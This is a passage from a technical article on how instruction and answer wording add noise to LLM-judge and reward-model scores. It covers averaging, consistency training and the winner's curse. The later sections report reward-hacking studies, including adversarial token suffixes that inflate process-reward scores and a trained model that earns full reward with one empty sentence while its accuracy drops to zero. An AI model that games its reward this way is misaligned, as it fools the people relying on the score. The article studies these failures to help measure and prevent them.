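- The claim in one sentence, including whether it covers one instruction and judge or any reasonable ones.
- The exact judge or reward model, the full instruction, the rating scale and the temperature. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), a more detailed prompt lowered judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models lowered it by up to 56.1.
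- The number of items, wordings and reruns, and the number of independent groups if items are related. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that allowing for the groups tripled the standard error.
- The number of refusals and unreadable answers under each wording. Messing left out one MMLU wording that forgot to ask for a letter, so that many answers were cut off. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%.
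- How the paraphrases were made and checked, how much text they changed, and both the average and the spread of their score changes.
- The gap and its standard error from paired differences, for every wording and not just the average. For a judge, Yorke also recommends reporting how many individual verdicts changed, next to the same figure for an unchanged rerun of each set-up.
- What the interval treats as a sample and what it keeps fixed. The published intervals for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, cover only reruns of the same 89 tasks, and they separate 4 of 16 neighbouring pairs of models. When Messing also allowed for other tasks and other agent software, no pair stayed separate.
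- The smallest effect that would matter, the smallest that the design could detect, and the total number of comparisons. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, corrects for every pairwise comparison between models by default, including the ones a researcher might prefer to leave out.

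## Reducing wording noise, and what it does when reward is optimised

Averaging a score over several wordings reduces wording noise but needs more calls to the grader. Training a grader to score paraphrases alike avoids the extra calls but can lower its accuracy. Neither method makes a score safe to optimise, because a system that picks or learns whatever scores highest will also pick or learn wordings that happen to raise the score, and their effect then no longer averages out.

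### Averaging over wordings

If wording noise is independent from one wording to the next, averaging over five wordings reduces a standard deviation of 0.6 to 0.27. Wordings that resemble each other help less. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the variance of an average of k judgments whose errors have a standard deviation of s and a correlation of ρ:

$$s^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right]$$

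Arbuzov's arithmetic is for panels of evaluators, but it also applies to wordings. With a correlation of 0.3, five wordings are equivalent to 2.3 independent ones, and no number of wordings is equivalent to more than 3.3. Five rewrites from one language model that rephrases text in similar ways each time may therefore be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones.

Subasic and colleagues compared several ways to combine the ratings a judge gives under five wordings of its instruction. The table shows each method's correlation with human ratings on the three of their datasets that include human ratings.

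| Dataset | Original wording | Best single wording | Most common rating | Average | Majority rating only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPHELD | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

The last column accepts a rating only if more than half of the wordings agree on it. It has the highest correlations, but it seems to leave out the items without a majority, which are probably the hardest. When the researchers used the average rating for those items, the correlations were 0.61, 0.51 and 0.52, worse than plain averaging on two of the three datasets. Plain averaging keeps every item and still beats the best single wording by 0.05 to 0.10, so it is the safer default.

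Some of this gain may come from asking five times, whatever the wording. Subasic and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare their method with five runs of a single prompt.

To save calls, they also trained a small classifier to predict whether the judge's first verdict will match the majority. If it predicts a match, the judge stops after one call. They report that this takes 1.99 calls per item instead of five and reaches 86% of the decisions that full aggregation would reach. The cost is probably too optimistic. It comes from this sum:

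$$0.694 \times 1 + 0.306 \times 4.25 = 1.99$$

Here 4.25 is the average number of calls when the judge continues past the first wording, and 69.4% is the classifier's success rate on items whose first verdict already matches the majority. On the other items, the classifier triggers more wordings 85% of the time, so those items take about 3.8 calls on average. On rating scales, the original wording matched the majority in only 44% of cases, so the average there should be close to three calls, which is still a useful saving. For yes/no questions, Subasic and colleagues suggest skipping aggregation because the first verdict nearly always matches the majority. That seems reasonable unless one answer is rare and important.

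Averaging over wordings can't remove a preference that appears under all of them. For example, a judge that favours long answers under every version of its instruction will also favour them on average. Averaging also poses a practical problem for reward models, because it requires paraphrasing each response, which usually takes far more work than scoring the paraphrases.

### Training a reward model to ignore wording

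Wu and colleagues reduce wording noise during training instead. Their training data has a target score s for each response y, and Llama-3-70B wrote a paraphrase ỹ of each response. The reward model, RM, learns to minimise the average of

$$(RM(x,y)-s)^2 + \alpha\,(RM(x,y)-RM(x,\tilde y))^2$$

The first term rewards accuracy, and the second penalises any difference between the scores of the original and the paraphrase. The constant α, which they set to 10, controls the strength of the penalty. They paraphrased only the responses because paraphrasing prompts did worse in early tests. For comparison, they trained a second model on the same paraphrases, treating them as ordinary extra examples with the original's target score.

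| Category | Points lost to paraphrase: standard | Extra examples | Consistency penalty | Original accuracy: standard | Extra examples | Consistency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 5.0 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 93.6% | 93.0% | 90.5% |
| Chat Hard | 6.6 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 70.6% | 67.5% | 66.4% |
| Safety | 11.8 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 84.6% | 79.8% | 78.9% |
| Reasoning | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 86.6% | 85.2% | 84.9% |

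The model with the penalty loses less accuracy on Chat and Safety, but it also starts from a lower accuracy. Subtracting the loss from the original accuracy gives the approximate accuracy on paraphrased pairs. On Chat, this is 88.6% for the standard model and 89.1% with the penalty, a gain of only half a point on the pairs the penalty was supposed to help with. The penalty gained about two points on Safety and lost four on Chat Hard. The model with extra examples did slightly better than the one with the penalty in all three categories.

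The stronger evidence for the penalty comes from changes the model never saw in training, such as typos and irrelevant inserted text. With the penalty, the average accuracy loss from these changes fell from 15.9 to 8.3 points on Chat and from 17.1 to 8.9 on Chat Hard, while extra examples reduced it only to 12.7 and 13.3. Across all the changes, accuracy rose by about three to four points in every category except Safety, where it fell by two.

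Wu and colleagues also tested whether the more consistent reward model chooses better answers. A language model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. Llama-3-70B then compared the two selections and preferred the more consistent model's in up to 59% of cases. To check whether length explained this, Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on pairs that differed by at most three tokens. The more consistent model won 58% and 57% of these on two sets of prompts, but this is weak evidence because each test had only 100 to 250 pairs. Llama-3-70B also wrote the training paraphrases, so a different judge would have been better.

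### A constant score has no wording noise

A reward model that gives every response a 3 is perfectly stable under rewording but useless. The first term of the training objective prevents this extreme, but a milder version can still occur.

Suppose that a model's score is the target quality plus wording noise, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, and that training can only multiply the whole score by a factor a. If the noise in the original and the paraphrase is independent, the expected loss and the best factor are

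$$(a-1)^2 + 0.25\,a^2(1+2\alpha), \qquad a = \frac{1}{1+0.25(1+2\alpha)}$$

The best factor is 0.8 without the penalty and 0.16 with α = 10. Wording noise and the real differences between answers both fall by four fifths, and the ranking of the answers doesn't change. An actual reward model can also learn to rely on better features of the text, which is the purpose of the penalty, but a smaller spread under rewording doesn't show that it has.

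This is another reason to divide wording noise by the spread of scores among answers to the same prompt, and to report ranking accuracy alongside it. Accuracy on reworded pairs is more informative than the drop in accuracy from rewording, because a model can reduce the drop by doing worse on the original pairs.

### Newer training methods

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* trains reward models for both sensitivity and stability. For sensitivity, a language model makes a response better or worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. For stability, the reward model learns to score two answers equally when they are attached to an unrelated question, because neither answers it. The researchers also tried using paraphrases with equal scores instead, but they warn that a paraphraser may accidentally change the content.

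In one version of the experiment, accuracy on reWordBench's altered pairs rose from 60.0% to 67.9%, and accuracy on the original pairs also rose, from 80.6% to 85.2%. This is a better outcome than buying stability with accuracy. The resulting model also chose better answers than a standard one, according to GPT-4:

| Answers to choose from | New model's pick better | Standard model's pick better | Tie | New model's share without ties |
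|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.1% | 13.9% | 58.1% | 67% |
| 8 | 34.3% | 17.2% | 48.4% | 67% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 20.5% | 39.5% | 66% |
| 32 | 44.8% | 21.9% | 33.3% | 67% |

The gains hold as the number of answers grows, as the paper reports. But the last column suggests that the advantage in decided comparisons stays the same, and that the two models pick different answers more often when there are more to choose from.

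Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested a similar consistency penalty against deliberate attacks, in which a program edits a bad response for up to 512 rounds until it outscores the good one. Training on paraphrases gave only limited protection, so they left it out of their combined method, which uses other kinds of altered text. This doesn't contradict the results of Wu and colleagues, who tested changes that weren't tailored to the model.

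Other methods work on a finished reward model or on LLM judges. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) finds internal features that become unusually active when a rewording reverses a preference, and corrects for them without retraining the model. *FairJudge* (2026) trains an LLM judge with rewards for consistent verdicts, so that answer order, length and formatting affect its verdicts less.

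### Noise to a reader, a signal to an optimiser

Calling the effect of wording "noise" assumes that nobody chose the wording for its score. Suppose a reward model adds 0.4 to any answer that opens with "I'm sorry, but". Someone comparing two existing answers can treat the 0.4 as noise, but a system that searches for high scores can gain it on every prompt by using that opening.

Best-of-n selection is the simplest such search. Suppose that n answers to a prompt are equally good and that their rewards differ only through wording, so that answer i scores μ + s·zᵢ, where the zᵢ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The highest reward is μ plus s times the largest of the zᵢ. The chance that all n draws fall below z is Φ(z)ⁿ. Differentiating this gives the density of the largest draw, and its average is

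$$m_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\; n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz$$

where φ is the standard normal density. For n = 64, this is about 2.34. With s = 0.6, the winner scores 1.4 above the mean on average, although it is no better than the rest.

| Answers | m_n | Reward gain with s = 0.6 | Implied chance of beating an average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.62 | 65% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.06 | 74% |
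| 64 | 2.34 | 1.41 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 | 87% |

The last column applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the gain. The true chance is 50% in every row.

Real answers also differ in quality. If quality has a standard deviation of σ_q on the reward scale and is independent of the wording noise, the total reward gain splits into two parts:

$$\text{quality gain} = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+s^2}}\,m_n, \qquad \text{wording gain} = \frac{s^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+s^2}}\,m_n$$

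The second part matches Arbuzov's formula for how much a selection process overestimates its winner. With σ_q = 0.8 and s = 0.6, the highest-scoring of 64 answers gains 2.34 in reward, of which 1.50 is quality and 0.84 is wording. Selecting with noise-free scores would have gained 1.88 in quality, so the noise removes a fifth of the possible improvement.

In this model, a larger n always improves quality, and wording always accounts for 36% of the gain in reward. Selection is still worthwhile, but its benefit is smaller than the reward suggests. Quality would fall under stronger selection only if high-scoring wordings were worse answers, for example because the reward model gives higher scores to confident claims and the most confident answers are often wrong.

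Averaging the scores of five wordings of each of the 64 answers also helps, raising the quality gain from 1.50 to 1.78 and reducing the wording gain to 0.20. This takes 256 paraphrases per prompt, so it would make sense to reword only the few answers with the highest initial scores.

### Measuring the winner again

Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) offers a correction for the winner's measured performance. For ordinary measurement error, a simpler remedy is to measure the winner again. But a reward model gives the same text nearly the same inflated score each time, so detecting the overestimate requires new wordings or another grader.

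The same problem affects researchers who keep a change to a model whenever the model's score goes up. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives an example in which a change makes the model worse by e, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of e. The score still rises about 16% of the time, and in those cases the measurement is too high by 1.53e on average. If e is 0.3, an accepted change appears to improve the model by about 0.16 on average when it actually makes it worse by 0.3. A team that tries many changes and keeps the ones that seem to work will accept some harmful ones.

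### When the reward rises during training

Best-of-n can only choose among answers that a model already writes, whereas reinforcement learning changes what the model writes. A phrase that appeared in one answer in a hundred may then appear in nearly all of them. Because the answers would share this shift in wording, the usual standard error would not reveal it.

An ordinary paraphrase baseline may not give one either, because it measures how far scores move when someone rewords a text without trying to raise the score. A search for wording that changes the score can move it much further. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* describes a program that finds the words with the most influence on a reward model's scores, has GPT-4o replace them with close equivalents, and repeats this until the preference reverses. In one example, someone says they feel better when drunk. The reward model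 at first preferred a reply suggesting breathing exercises to one expressing pleasure that the person enjoys drinking. Light rewording of both replies reversed that preference.

Tiwari and colleagues used a cruder search that appends 100 optimised tokens to flawed mathematical solutions. On eight new solutions, the average score from Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter process reward model rose from 0.31 to 0.92. The average from the 7-billion-parameter version rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, so models differ a lot in how easily a search can exploit them.

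A reward increase after training therefore needs to be checked against a measure that wasn't used in training. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026), training a legal model with an additional reward for citing authentic statutes raised that reward from 0.542 to 0.934, while the score on legal tasks rose only from 0.667 to 0.669. The reward increase wasn't a wording effect, but only the separate task score showed that the model had hardly improved.

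Where answers can be right or wrong, correctness is the best check. Otherwise, the next best is a fresh judge, preferably from another company, with people reading a sample of the outputs. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trained models against one reward model and measured the result with another, ArmoRM. They also tested a penalty that keeps the rewards in each training batch centred on zero. With 8-billion-parameter reward models, the penalty made the trained chatbot's answers 40% shorter and raised its AlpacaEval win rate by 7%. The ordinary reward model had apparently been rewarding extra length that didn't help on AlpacaEval. A fresh judge isn't a guarantee because language models can share preferences, which is the main reason to include people.

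### Rewording the trained model's outputs

Paraphrasing a model's answers can show why their reward rose. Most of the increase should remain if it came from better reasoning, but it should disappear if it came from phrases that score well.

Tiwari and colleagues ran this test. They trained a small Qwen model on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, with Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter model providing the reward. They then scored its solutions to the 2025 problems:

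| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, then rephrased | 0.472 |

Training raised the reward by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 of that, or 43%. The researchers attribute the 0.169 to style and the remaining 0.226 to content.

The drop is good evidence that the model had learned to exploit style. In the paper's earlier tests of ordinary solutions, rephrasing lowered scores by only 0.02 on average, although those tests used the 7-billion-parameter version. Calling the rest "content" is misleading, because accuracy on the training problems never exceeded about 4%, so most of the 0.226 probably didn't come from better mathematics either. A paraphrase keeps the number of steps and the appearance of thoroughness, and the reward model may have scored those highly too. The 43% is therefore best read as a minimum for the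 exploited share.

The experiment also lacks a rephrased version of the solutions from before training. Without it, nobody can tell how much of the drop would have happened to any text that went through the same rewriter. The full test needs four averages, as in this invented example:

| | Original outputs | Reworded outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| After training | 2.4 | 1.5 |
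| Gain | 1.4 | 0.7 |

Half of the gain survives rewording. Comparing the original and reworded scores only after training would put the loss at 0.9, but 0.2 of that comes from the rewriter's general effect on scores. It also helps to have people compare some outputs with their rewordings, because the rewriter may have undone a real improvement in clarity from training.

A reward gain that survives paraphrasing can still be worthless. When Tiwari and colleagues trained the same Qwen model against Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which checks solutions for their first mistake, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to answer every problem with one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. Neither that sentence nor a paraphrase of it would contain a mathematical mistake, so rewording would probably have left the reward high.
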